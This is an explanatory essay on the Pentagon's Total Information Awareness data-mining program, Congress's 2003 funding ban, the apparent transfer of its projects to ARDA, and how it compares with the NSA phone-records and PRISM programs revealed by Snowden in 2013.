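# Total Information Awareness and the 2013 Snowden disclosures: did Congress end the program?

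## What was Total Information Awareness, and what did Congress forbid in 2003?

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a Pentagon research program that tried to find terrorists by searching for patterns in huge stores of personal and government data. It began in 2002, and Congress cut off its funding in September 2003. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications, disclosed how much telephone and internet data the agency was gathering, and many commentators thought they recognized the old program. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that TIA "never really went away. It just changed code names" in *NSA Storing Internet Data, Social Networking Data, on Pretty Much Everybody*. A Scientific American blog post was titled *U.S. Never Really Ended Creepy "Total Information Awareness" Program*.

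TIA was the idea of John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan. In September 2001 Poindexter was working for a contractor that designed early-warning software for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Five weeks after the September 11 attacks, he pitched a much larger system to DARPA's director under the title "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism", according to Government Executive's 2006 article *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels*. DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002, with Poindexter in charge.

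TIA was the name of the project in the office that joined the pieces into a working system. People also used the name for everything the office did, including software to translate foreign languages, recognize faces and gaits, query many databases at once and draw links between people.

### From an imagined plot to a search

Poindexter reasoned that terrorists must travel, make phone calls and buy things before they can attack, and that these acts leave records. Poindexter (2002), in *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, called those records the "transaction space" and compared finding terrorists in them to hunting submarines in an ocean of noise. The 9/11 hijackers were the model case. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) lists what they had done beforehand: flight lessons in which they showed interest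 in level flight but not in takeoff and landing, late purchases of one-way tickets with cash, bank deposits from abroad, and phone calls that tied them to one another. None of these acts had to be illegal, but someone who had seen them all together might have become suspicious in time.

Officials had many kinds of records in mind. In Government Executive's *Defense agency makes progress on homeland technologies* (2002), Poindexter's deputy, Robert Popp, mentioned credit card purchases, applications for pilot's licenses and science degrees. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) lists telephone calls, travel arrangements and purchases of critical materials. Another DARPA description, which the National Research Council quotes, includes car rentals and applications for passports, visas, work permits and driver's licenses. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA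 Is Dead--Long Live TIA* includes medical and police data, though the office's own health project, which aimed to detect a germ attack early, relied on aggregate or anonymized data.

DARPA described the procedure to Congress in May 2003. A "red team" of experienced analysts and other experts would invent an attack on the United States, drawing on past attacks and on guesses about how terrorists would adapt to new defenses. The team would then work out what the attackers would have to do beforehand and which of those acts would leave records. DARPA's examples were buying plane tickets to scout the target, paying for specialized training, and buying bomb materials. Together, such records would form a pattern, which analysts at the intelligence agencies would use to search whatever databases they had permission to search. DARPA stressed that the software would look for the activities the red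 team had predicted, not for anything that merely looked odd.

This is a pattern-based search. It uses many people's data and a description of behavior to identify suspects, whereas a detective usually starts with a suspect. DARPA conceded that the work is much easier when there is already a suspect, but argued that "sleeper" cells would have no known connection to identified terrorists. The office's Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery program instead began with people and places that already appeared in intelligence reports and looked for their connections.

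Partial matches would alert the analyst. DARPA wanted warnings within an hour of a triggering event, and patterns that covered at least 90 percent of known earlier foreign terrorist attacks. Other tools would then link the flagged people to associates, places and events, add other intelligence, and help rule out false leads. Analysts would use the results to write competing hypotheses about what the group was planning. Policy staff would turn those into a range of options, with the risks of each, for a decision-maker.

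Officials gave differing accounts of where the data would be stored. In a 2002 speech, Poindexter spoke of both "large-scale repositories" and treating databases around the world as if they were one. By May 2003, DARPA was assuring Congress that it had no plans for a "grand database" and that a query would leave the records with whoever held them. Either design would let the government search many innocent people's records, but it would keep those records itself only if it built central repositories.

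### Why a rare target produces so many false alarms

This is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. A red team imagines an attack on a dam and settles on a pattern to look for: within three months, someone flies twice to the nearest city, pays for a diving course and buys a certain chemical. The data cover 200 million adults, 1,000 of whom are plotting such an attack. The software is very good, flagging 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flagging only one innocent person in a thousand.

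So the software finds 900 plotters, but it also flags about 200,000 innocent people for ordinary things such as liking diving and owning a swimming pool. Only one in 223 people on the analyst's list is a plotter. If engineers made the software ten times more accurate, so that it wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, the list would still include about 20,000 innocent people, or 22 for every plotter, because innocent people outnumber plotters in the population by 200,000 to one.

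DARPA replied to this sort of arithmetic that nobody would become a suspect on a single match, because the system would apply several checks in turn. Additional checks do help. In the invented case, a second test that cleared 99 percent of the remaining innocent people and kept 90 percent of the plotters would leave about 2,000 innocents and 810 plotters, a list investigators could work through. But these figures hold only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. If both tests draw on the same habits, both will wrongly flag the diver with the swimming pool.

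Amy Belasco (2003), in *Total Information Awareness Programs*, did a similar calculation for the Congressional Research Service. Her example has a million records, already narrowed down from a larger set, with 5,000 terrorists among them. The software catches 30 percent of the terrorists and wrongly flags 30 percent of everyone else. Investigators must then check 300,000 cases to find 1,500 terrorists, or 200 cases for each one. She compared this with a trial of software for detecting credit card fraud, in which a fifth of the transactions were fraudulent and investigators would need to check only 2.6 cases for each fraud they found.

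Most of that gap comes from the rarity of terrorists, not from worse software. If the terrorist search in Belasco's example were as accurate as the fraud detector, which caught half the wrongdoers and flagged a fifth of the innocent, investigators would still have to check about 81 cases for each terrorist they found. Her figure of 5,000 terrorists was also high. It came from an FBI estimate of Al Qaeda operatives in the country that the government later dismissed, and experts thought the number was more likely in the hundreds.

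Nobody knew whether the real system could have done better. DARPA was building a simulated world of about 10 million people who phoned one another, traveled and shopped, and would generate billions of transactions. Red teams were planting mock plots in it for contractors to find. In May 2003 DARPA told Congress that it was just beginning these tests and had no results to report. It added that if the software could not pick out terrorists even in simulated data, there would be no reason to proceed.

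### The test network

TIA was still testing pattern searches of everyday transactions on data about imaginary people, but another part of the program was already handling real intelligence. In February 2002 Poindexter set up a classified computer network where agencies could try out tools without the year or two of vetting that a new product normally needed. The main site was at the Army's Intelligence and Security Command at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. Agencies joined by installing "nodes", desktop computers in their own offices that connected directly to the network.

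By May 2003 DARPA listed nine participants in the network: the Army command, the NSA, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's Counterintelligence Field Activity, and four other military commands and centers. The NSA had begun installing its nodes early that year. According to Government Executive, the network grew from 7 to 250 users in its first year and had 23 nodes and 320 users by August 2003. Users tested at least four dozen tools on real intelligence data and shared highly classified databases of known or suspected terrorists and the people and places connected with them.

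Some of this work was operational. In 2003 a Pentagon task force at Guantánamo Bay had hundreds of interrogation reports in which some detainees named the same people and places or claimed to know each other. Analysts ran the reports through TIA's link-analysis tools, which chart connections between people, and interrogators used the results in the next round of questioning. The account of how well this worked comes from Popp, who had helped run the program and called the results very valuable. There is little doubt that the work took place, though. Belasco had already reported in March 2003 that DARPA was trying its tools on information from the Guantánamo prisoners, and DARPA told Congress about work on data from detainees from Afghanistan and on Iraq's weapons.

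TIA was therefore more than a research project. Pentagon auditors reached much the same view in the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), noting that development and the move into operational use were going on at the same time. DARPA affirmed that the tests used only synthetic data and intelligence that the government had already obtained lawfully. That intelligence could include data on Americans, since Belasco found that the Fort Belvoir tests could draw on 13 categories of information about them that Pentagon rules allow intelligence units to collect. But none of these accounts describes TIA searching the shopping or travel records of the general public.

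### From the newspapers to the vote

The office ran the program openly, partly to attract ideas, and technology journalists had written about it. The program drew national attention in November 2002, with a report in *The New York Times* and then William Safire's column in the same paper, *You Are a Suspect* (2002). Safire warned of a computerized dossier on every citizen, built from commercial and government files, and insisted that this was "not some far-out Orwellian scenario". He also reminded readers of the Iran-Contra affair, the secret sale of missiles to Iran to fund rebels in Nicaragua. A court had convicted Poindexter over the affair in 1990, but an appeals court had overturned the convictions a year later. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, barred Poindexter from speaking in public.

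The privacy group EPIC, in *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)*, described the system as a way to give law enforcement private data without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing. DARPA answered that TIA would not change which data the government could lawfully obtain. That may have been true, but it offered little reassurance, because DARPA also remarked in its list of relevant laws that few, if any, statutes flatly prohibit government access to information. The Pentagon official who oversaw DARPA had also told reporters that a successful TIA would go to law enforcement as well as to intelligence agencies.

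In February 2003 Congress imposed its first restrictions on TIA, proposed by Senator Ron Wyden. The administration had ninety days to send Congress a detailed report on the program or lose the funding, unless the president certified that a report was impracticable and that stopping the work would endanger national security. The Pentagon could not deploy any part of TIA, or transfer it to another agency, without specific approval from Congress. Military operations overseas and foreign intelligence work against people who were not "US persons" were exempt. Research continued in the meantime. According to Belasco, DARPA had already committed $7.4 million of that year's $10 million for the integration project.

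DARPA delivered the report on May 20 and changed the program's name to Terrorism Information Awareness. It said the old name had given some people the impression that the system was for compiling dossiers on citizens. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003), one of the group's directors called both the program and the way the government was promoting it Orwellian.

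Late in July the *Times* revealed that Poindexter's office was studying, as a side project, a futures market in which terrorism analysts would bet on likely attacks. Such markets can forecast prices and elections quite well, and some economists liked the idea, but it looked grotesque coming from that office. Less than two weeks later, the Pentagon forced Poindexter to resign over the project. On September 24 a conference committee of the House and Senate voted to end TIA's funding. Both chambers agreed, and the ban became law on September 30.

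IEEE Spectrum put the programs' budgets at about $140 million for fiscal 2003 and about $169 million for 2004. Belasco's figures are similar, with requests of $137.5 million and $169.2 million, but they cover the whole office. A quarter of the 2003 total was for machine translation. The integration project, TIA in the narrow sense, accounted for $10 million in 2003 and $20 million in 2004. Pentagon officials who spoke of a $10 million program and critics who spoke of more than $100 million were therefore both right.

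### Section 8131

Congress wrote the ban into Section 8131 of the Defense Department's spending act for 2004. The full text is in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003).

Subsection (a) bars every agency from obligating (legally committing) money from "this or any other Act" for the Terrorism Information Awareness Program. That ruled out the simplest way around the ban, paying for the same work from a different budget.

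Subsection (c) defines the program broadly. The definition covers TIA under either of its names and "any successor program", whether DARPA or any other part of the federal government funds it. It also includes the individual components that DARPA had developed. On this wording alone, renaming the program or moving it to another agency would not have taken it outside the definition.

But subsection (a) also exempted and authorized a program for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". Its description is in a classified annex, a secret document that accompanies a spending law and sets out how agencies are to use intelligence money. The funds came from the National Foreign Intelligence Program, which the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and other agencies manage jointly. The public could therefore learn the exempt program's title, purpose and source of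 money, but not what it consisted of.

The drafters probably saw some overlap between the classified program and TIA, since a program outside the ban would not need an exemption. This isn't proof, because lawyers also write exemptions out of caution. Government Executive later reported that the exempt program was TIA, which was being moved to NSA headquarters. Congress did not hide that something had survived. Senator Daniel Inouye said on September 25 that the conferees had "agreed to allow this effort to continue", as Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported the next day.

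Subsection (b) lets agencies deploy the exempt tools only in lawful military operations outside the United States, or in lawful foreign intelligence activities "conducted wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". The last phrase has no geographic limit, so an agency could use the tools inside the country as long as every target was a non-citizen, although IEEE Spectrum took the subsection to rule out domestic use. The subsection also protects fewer people than the February law, which covered "US persons", a term that includes permanent residents as well as citizens. Its limits apply to "deployment or implementation", not to research and testing. The word "wholly" seems to rule out searching records that mix citizens with foreigners, but Congress did not specify how anyone would check.

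The order to close Poindexter's office is not in the Act at all. It is in the joint explanatory statement, in which the House and Senate negotiators explained the bill. They directed that the office "be terminated immediately" and named the only projects of its that DARPA could keep:

- Bio-Event Advanced Leading Indicator Recognition Technology, which looked for early signs of a biological attack in health data;
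- Rapid Analytic Wargaming, which simulated unconventional threats for training and for military commands;
- Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment, which tried to predict how terrorists would behave and react;
- Automated Speech and Text Exploitation in Multiple Languages, including two projects named Babylon and Symphony.

IEEE Spectrum counted eight surviving projects because it counted the language work as five. It put their combined 2004 budget request at $51.2 million, about 30 percent of what DARPA had wanted for the whole office.

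The negotiators also declared that these projects "are not components of TIA for the purposes of section 8131". They had to do so because the definition in subsection (c) covered any component of the program as well as the program itself. The declaration is doubtful as a description, since the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General counted three of the four projects as original parts of TIA. DARPA's earlier budget papers had also named the biological project, one of the wargaming projects and some of the translation work as parts of the system.

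DARPA could no longer run any of the office's other projects, including the database project, link discovery, social network analysis, face and gait recognition, and the research on privacy controls that Poindexter had commissioned.

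## Were the NSA programs that Snowden disclosed the same thing as Total Information Awareness?

On June 5, 2013, almost ten years after Congress cut off TIA's funding, *The Guardian* published a secret court order that Snowden had leaked. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance requests behind closed doors, had ordered a Verizon subsidiary that served businesses to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls within the United States and between the United States and other countries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Government Gathers Phone Records of Verizon Customers* pointed out that the order named no target and covered future calls. The next day, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* disclosed PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails and other messages from US internet companies.

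### Following calls outward from a suspect

The Verizon order was one of many. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal agency, later described the whole Section 215 program. From May 2006 the court issued orders to certain telephone companies and renewed them about every ninety days. Each day the companies sent the NSA nearly all their new calling records, most of them for calls within the United States. The NSA kept the records in a central database for up to five years.

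Each call record listed the two phone numbers, the date, time and length of the call, and some technical details of its route. It did not include names, addresses or anything the callers said. The companies also removed the cell-tower data that would have shown where a mobile phone was. Still, the government could match a number to a name using a reverse telephone directory or a subpoena.

Analysts had to start each search from a "seed", usually a phone number, and one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organization listed in the court's orders. In the Board's example, one intelligence report shows that someone has emailed a known suspect to further terrorist activity, and another gives a phone number the sender is believed to use. Together, the two reports would justify approving the number.

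Software then traced the seed's contacts. The first "hop" reached every number that had been in contact with the seed, the second reached the contacts of those numbers, and the third reached their contacts. The software was designed to block a fourth. If every number had 75 new contacts, a search starting from one suspect's number would reach 75 numbers on the first hop, 75 × 75 = 5,625 on the second, and 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 on the third. NSA technicians could remove "high volume" numbers from the data beforehand, presumably because a number that many people call would link people with no other connection.

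In 2012 the court also let the NSA run these searches automatically for every approved seed and put the results in a separate repository, the "corporate store". The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds that year. The Board estimated that about 300 seeds would fill the store with records involving more than 120 million phone numbers. This estimate assumes that the chains never overlap, although real chains would. Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without starting from a suspicious number.

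### PRISM and "direct access"

PRISM collected data on far fewer people than the phone program did, but it collected much more about each, including the contents of their messages. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) illustrates the process with an imaginary foreigner, John Target, who uses an American email service to discuss terrorism with associates. The NSA first checks that he is not a "US person", that he is abroad, and that his account is likely to yield foreign intelligence. The FBI then sends the address to the email company on the NSA's behalf. The company must hand over everything sent to or from that address until the government withdraws the request.

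The request has to specify an account or something similar, not a keyword such as "bomb" or a person's name. The government estimated that it had 89,138 targets under Section 702 in 2013. Each year, the surveillance court reviewed the categories of intelligence the government wanted and the rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' information, but it did not approve individual targets. The NSA also received messages that Americans exchanged with targets, and could keep those messages under the rules.

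Section 702 also covered a less selective method, "upstream" collection, in which telecommunications companies helped the NSA screen traffic on the main internet cables. It picked up messages to and from a target's address, as well as messages between other people that mentioned the address. As of 2011, upstream collection brought in about 26.5 million internet transactions a year. But PRISM supplied 91 percent of the internet communications the NSA acquired under Section 702.

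The first news reports described something more sweeping. Barton Gellman and Laura Poitras wrote in the *Post* that the NSA and FBI were "tapping directly into the central servers of nine leading U.S. Internet companies". The version on the Pulitzer Prizes' page of the paper's winning work, *The Washington Post* (2014), has a headline about the companies' denials. Glenn Greenwald wrote in *The Guardian* of "direct access" to the companies' systems. Google replied that it had never heard of PRISM and that the government had neither direct access nor a "back door" to its data centers.

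James Joyner collected the objections in Outside the Beltway's *NSA PRISM Story Overhyped*. Greenwald had defended his wording by citing an NSA document that referred to "collection directly from the servers" of the companies. One critic, Bob Cesca, answered that a company could have pulled the data from its own servers, vetted it and left it somewhere for the NSA to download. Another, Ed Bott, found that the *Post* had rewritten its story overnight without telling readers. The new version no longer said the companies had "knowingly participated", but it kept the line about tapping their servers.

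The companies' denials were also narrow. Schneier on Security's *Government Secrets and the Need for Whistle-blowers* noted that a company might know the program by another name, and that a company with no back door could still hand over the data. The Board described roughly that arrangement a year later. The companies did give the NSA people's messages under legal compulsion, but the NSA had to request them account by account. With unrestricted access to the servers, it could have searched everybody's mail for signs of a plot, which would have been much closer to what Poindexter had in mind.

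### Who saw TIA in the leaks

People were already linking newer surveillance programs to TIA before Snowden's leaks. In 2012 the intelligence writer James Bamford described a $2 billion data center that the NSA was building in Utah as "in some measure, the realization" of TIA. John Horgan quoted this in a June 2013 Scientific American post, along with an interview he had done shortly before the first disclosure with David Farber, whom he called the "Grandfather of the Internet". Farber suspected that newer surveillance programs continued TIA and said, "I can't get anyone to deny that there's a common thread there." That is weak evidence, because officials who cannot discuss a secret program cannot deny claims about it either. The data center is limited evidence too, because it shows how much data the NSA could store but not how its analysts would search it.

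On June 6, Juan Cole, a historian at the University of Michigan, wrote in *NSA-Verizon Surveillance* (Cole, 2013) that Americans were living in "the United States of Total Information Awareness". He supposed that the NSA was checking the phone records against numbers used by Al Qaeda and also looking for interesting patterns, such as thirty Chechens in the United States regularly calling one number in Dagestan. Checking against known numbers was a fair guess at what the NSA did, but the pattern-based search is the part that would have made the program resemble TIA.

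Others stressed that TIA had survived. Coleen Rowley, a former FBI agent who had exposed the bureau's failures before 9/11, wrote for CNN that TIA had gone "underground", and thought it had been reborn as dozens of programs across all 16 intelligence agencies. Schneier on Security made a similar claim in June: "It didn't die; it just changed names and split into many smaller programs." In October Schneier called a single NSA program, which mapped people's contacts, "basically Total Information Awareness". He had also written, in a post listed among Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "Total Information Awareness"*, that TIA was back under a different name, referring to new rules for the National Counterterrorism Center. If TIA did split into many programs, all of these statements could be true, but the claim is very hard to test because almost any large government database could count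 as one of the pieces.

The journalist Shane Harris traced the history of these programs in his 2010 book *The Watchers*. On NPR's Fresh Air on June 19, he said that TIA's research had moved to the NSA and that TIA and the NSA programs had similar aims. He also said that TIA itself "was always research, it was never operational". Richelson (2013) was more cautious. *The Snowden Affair*, his collection of documents for the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, included papers on TIA but described it only as "an earlier proposal for massive data collection".

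### The comparison, feature by feature

| | TIA | Section 215 program | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Purchases, travel, calls, visas and more (planned); synthetic data and existing intelligence (in tests) | Metadata on nearly all calls handled by certain US phone companies | Emails, chats and files from chosen accounts |
| **Where a search starts** | A pattern of behavior | A suspect's number | A foreign target's account |
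| **Stage** | Research, with some tools in use on real intelligence | In operation | In operation |
| **Legal authority** | Whatever powers the user agencies already had | Court orders under the Patriot Act | Section 702, with yearly court review |
| **Secrecy** | Public program with a classified test network | Secret until June 2013 | Public law, secret program |
| **Privacy controls** | Hidden identities and search logs (planned) | No names, approved seeds, logs of database queries | Limits on who can be a target and on the use of Americans' data |

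The Section 215 program went further than TIA in one way, because the NSA built a central store of Americans' call records, while DARPA had assured Congress in 2003 that it had no plans for a "grand database". But the NSA's store held only one kind of record, and Poindexter's method depended on combining several. PRISM could produce a much fuller picture of a person, but only of people the NSA had already selected or those who wrote to them.

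The programs differed most in how a search began. TIA's analysts would have started with a description of a plot and no suspect, whereas the NSA's started with a suspect and looked for others who were involved. The NSA told the Board that it ran no pattern-based searches of the phone records. The court's orders support this claim, since they allowed analysts to search the full database only by following contacts from an approved seed. The NSA broke the court's rules several times, but the Board found no significant deliberate misuse.

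In the corporate store, however, the court allowed "the full range" of the NSA's analytic methods, and analysts could combine the call records with data from other sources. The NSA was therefore allowed to search a very large number of Americans' call records for patterns, provided that each call was within three hops of a suspect. It is not publicly known whether anyone ran such a search.

Starting from a suspect also doesn't keep innocent people out. In the hypothetical search for an attack on a dam, the software wrongly flagged about 200,000 people. One three-hop query could open the calling records of about 400,000 phone numbers. The NSA did not treat all those people as suspects, as users of a pattern search might have, but its analysts could look through their calling records.

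Poindexter's office had also worked on searches that start from a known person, as part of its link discovery project. Contact chaining does much the same with phone calls, so the Section 215 program was fairly similar to that project, though not to the pattern search that made TIA notorious. Police and spies had been tracing suspects' contacts long before either program existed.

TIA was also at an earlier stage than the NSA programs. DARPA's call for proposals, which EPIC quotes, planned for five years of research, with "leave-behind prototypes" along the way. Some of TIA's tools did reach working analysts, but nobody ran the planned search on the public's records. In 2013 the Section 215 program was collecting Americans' call records every day, with a court's approval. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board nevertheless concluded that the court had misread the law, because Section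 215 let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, while the NSA was collecting records in bulk without connecting them to any particular investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, as the Board later noted.

Because TIA was public, people could object to it before it was finished. Senator Ron Wyden, who had proposed the first restrictions on TIA in 2003, knew about the NSA's collection of phone records but could not discuss it openly. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no. Richelson recounts that Clapper had to explain himself after the leaks.

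### The contact maps

An NSA practice disclosed in September resembled TIA more than either of the June programs did. *N.S.A. Gathers Data on Social Connections of U.S. Citizens* (Risen and Poitras, 2013, *The New York Times*) reported that since 2010 the agency had been using its collections to graph some Americans' social connections. The graphs could identify people's associates, their traveling companions and their locations at certain times. The Section 215 records had no names and no cell-tower data, so the NSA must have been combining several sources, much as Poindexter had proposed.

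The scale was also reminiscent of TIA. Schneier pointed to a passage about the NSA's 2013 budget request, which described a repository that could take in 20 billion "record events" a day and make them available to analysts within 60 minutes. DARPA had also set a one-hour target for TIA, but it wanted software to find something suspicious in the data and give a warning within an hour of a triggering event. The contact maps resembled TIA in how they combined data, but each started with a particular person. Based on what the *Times* disclosed, they were closer to the office's link analysis than to its search for unknown plotters.

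### The privacy appliance

Some of those who made the comparison thought the NSA's version was worse, because it lacked the protections Poindexter had planned. The main one was a "privacy appliance", which he described in an interview for American RadioWorks' *John Poindexter* as a device that would sit on top of a database and check each user's query. On Fresh Air, Harris explained that the computer would have hidden people's identities from the analyst, who would have needed a court order to learn them.

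Suppose a search turned up someone who had scouted a dam and bought explosives. The analyst would see the trips and purchases under a code. To get the name, the government would have to persuade a judge that these records were suspicious enough. The system would also log searches, so an overseer could later check whether analysts had looked at innocent people.

Harris (2012) had already argued in a *New York Times* op-ed that the NSA should have listened to everything Poindexter had to say. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Put A Premium On Collecting Info*, he wrote that the agency had adopted many of Poindexter's ideas but left out the anonymizing software and the audit logs. On the radio he made the same criticism of Stellar Wind, the surveillance that President Bush had authorized after 9/11, calling it "sort of like TIA but let off the leash". Under Stellar Wind, the NSA had intercepted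 calls and emails without warrants and without much care to keep innocent people out.

But this compares an operating program with a plan that was never carried out. Poindexter called the appliance a "concept", and Congress stopped the privacy research along with most of the office's other work. Nobody showed that the appliance could protect people in a working system. Poindexter also told American RadioWorks that Congress and the executive branch would decide whether to put TIA's technology into operation, so he could not have promised that they would keep his safeguards.

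The design also had a problem that better engineering would not have solved. In the dam example, only one in 223 people on the analyst's list was a plotter. A judge would have had to unmask hundreds of innocent people to find each plotter, or refuse and leave the analyst with a list of codes. Hiding names also offers limited protection, since a few trips and purchases may be enough to identify someone.

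By 2013 the Section 215 program had partial versions of both safeguards. The phone records came without names, and the court required a log of every query of the full database. But NSA officials gave the approval, whereas Poindexter had wanted a judge to give it. The court's logging requirement also did not cover searches of the corporate store, although the Board noted that other NSA rules may have required a record of those.

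## Did Congress end the program or drive it underground?

The claim that TIA went "underground" dates from the time of the ban. In 2003 David Sobel, EPIC's general counsel, told IEEE Spectrum that closing Poindexter's office was a good first step but would not end the government's data mining. "It drives them underground," he said.

As the bill went to President Bush, Fox News reported in *Pentagon terror surveillance project sharply trimmed* that Congress had "secretly transferred" some of the program's research to other agencies and would not specify which parts. A Senate aide said the transferred research included collaborative tools, which help analysts at different agencies combine scraps of intelligence. It was unclear whether it also included the scanning of travel, credit card and medical records.

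In February 2004, Sniffen (2004) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, that the surviving work included some of the 18 data-mining projects in Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, according to people who knew the contracts. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists called the whole affair "a shell game". The story ran widely, including at CBS News as *Fed Data-Mining Research Lives On*.

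A week later, The Washington Times (2004) reported that the Defense Department said it had not shared the data-mining technology it had researched for TIA. That is hard to reconcile with Sniffen's account, unless the department was using "shared" or "data-mining" narrowly.

The press published the new names of TIA projects seven years before Snowden's leaks, though encyclopedia articles sometimes credit him with revealing that the projects continued under new names. No published Snowden document seems to mention TIA or the renamed projects. The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* includes internal NSA newsletters from March 2003 through 2006, the period of the transfer. The summaries for late May to December 2003 in The Intercept's *Snowden's SIDToday Files* (2016) mention neither TIA nor the office that took it over. This is weak evidence of absence, because for the second half of 2003 that batch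 contains only installments of running series, such as staff members' accounts of postings abroad.

### Basketball, Topsail and the test network

The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which paid companies and universities to do computer research, took over. George Tenet, the CIA director, founded it in 1998 on the model of DARPA. According to Sniffen, it had only eight technologists. ARDA worked inside NSA headquarters and relied on the NSA for administrative support, but it served all the intelligence agencies. When people say TIA moved to the NSA, they usually mean it moved to ARDA.

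Shane Harris identified two of the transferred projects in National Journal in February 2006. One was the Information Awareness Prototype System, the architecture that would have tied TIA's tools together. In late 2002, the consulting firm Hicks & Associates had won a $19 million contract to build it. Brian Sharkey, an executive there, was a friend of Poindexter's and had helped him pitch TIA to the Pentagon.

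After the ban, Sharkey emailed his subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and would let them continue much of their previous work under the name "Basketball". Harris's sources confirmed that the sponsor was ARDA. Another Hicks employee reminded the staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

Basketball appears in a public Pentagon document on agreements made in fiscal 2004, which calls it a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" that would warn of threats early and help officials decide what to do. The 2002 contract documents for TIA's prototype use exactly the same words. Contractors reuse their descriptions, so the shared wording alone would prove little, but together with Sharkey's emails it makes this the best documented of the transfers. The Pentagon document also shows that Basketball was fully funded until at least September 2004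 and was being tested at a center run by ARDA and SAIC, the large contractor that owned Hicks. Harris could not establish whether the work was still under way in 2006.

The other project was Genoa II, which developed software to help analysts and policy staff anticipate attacks and decide how to respond. Intelligence sources confirmed that ARDA renamed it "Topsail". In October 2005 SAIC won a $3.7 million contract for Topsail, and the government's press release repeated the standard description of Genoa II almost word for word.

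Genoa II covered the later stages of Poindexter's procedure, when analysts already had something suspicious to discuss, so its survival does not show that the search of everyone's transactions survived. Michael Hirsh of Newsweek, whom SourceWatch quotes, had reported earlier in February 2006 that "the core of TIA survives" as Topsail, while Harris considered Basketball the core.

The third piece was the classified test network. In June 2006 Government Executive reported that ARDA had taken it over in late 2003 and removed TIA from its name. By 2006 it was called the Research Development and Experimental Collaboration (RDEC). ARDA kept up the schedule of experiments, which Poindexter had named after winds. The whole network had 23 nodes in August 2003, and by December 2004 the NSA alone had at least 15.

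The evidence that RDEC was TIA's old network comes from documents and former officials. RDEC was certainly in use, because Lewis Shepherd of the Defense Intelligence Agency discussed it on the record. He said it let analysts run repeated keyword searches on many streams of data, and called it the most successful attempt yet to get analysts from different agencies working together on terrorism.

Basketball and RDEC may have been parts of the same effort. In Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program* (2003), Sharkey said his job on TIA was to maintain the experimental network and supply its users with tools. He denied that his team was mining data on US citizens or building files on them.

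### What stayed and what ended

Congressional officials would not tell the Associated Press which projects they had killed and which they had moved, so any public inventory is incomplete.

| Part of the office's work | What became of it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype system | Went to ARDA as Basketball | Emails, matching contract language, unnamed sources |
| Genoa II | Went to ARDA as Topsail | Matching contract language, unnamed sources |
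| Test network | Went to ARDA, later called RDEC | Documents, former officials |
| Link discovery | Some of its 18 projects went to intelligence agencies | Unnamed people who knew the contracts |
| Translation, wargaming, detection of germ attacks | Stayed openly at DARPA | Negotiators' published statement |
| Face and gait recognition | Lost its DARPA funding; any transfer unclear | Press reports from 2003 |
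| Large database project | Ended at DARPA; any transfer unclear | Negotiators' published statement |
| Privacy software | Ended | Its researchers, on the record |

Privacy SOS, a site run by the ACLU of Massachusetts, lists further projects that it says moved to the NSA. One is a system by 21st Century Technologies, a Texas company, for tracking "deceptive terrorist activity". Another entry, about harvesting what people post on social networks, quotes a New Scientist article on research that could help the NSA build personal profiles, but the quoted passage does not connect the research with TIA. Adding any data mining that ARDA paid for can easily lengthen a list of surviving TIA projects.

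The loss of the privacy research is much better established, because the people who did it complained publicly. Sniffen (2004), in *Data mining continues amid privacy concerns*, interviewed two of them for the Associated Press that March. Teresa Lunt of the Palo Alto Research Center had been writing privacy software for the database project. It would have hidden identities, logged searches, and shown each analyst only the data he or she had permission to see. Latanya Sweeney of Carnegie Mellon University had written software to protect patients' privacy in the project that looked for germ attacks.

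Lunt offered to adapt her software for ARDA, whose research was very similar to some of Poindexter's. She said ARDA told her that it did not want to enter "any area Congress doesn't want to fund". Yet ARDA was already funding the prototype and the test network, which had also belonged to TIA. Presumably the difference was that the classified exemption covered analysis tools but not privacy tools. Sweeney presented her work to several agencies, which "came through with zero dollars". DARPA kept the germ-attack project but did not pay for a public trial of her software.

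Government Executive later reported that ARDA had also given up on audit trails. ARDA told Sniffen that it obeyed all privacy laws and had given its researchers no government or private data, but would not say whether it was funding privacy research.

### Did the NSA's surveillance descend from TIA?

The transfers show that some TIA research continued, but not that the NSA's surveillance grew out of it. The dates are evidence against that origin for the NSA's data collection. President Bush authorized Stellar Wind on October 4, 2001, and Poindexter pitched TIA to DARPA eleven days later, on October 15.

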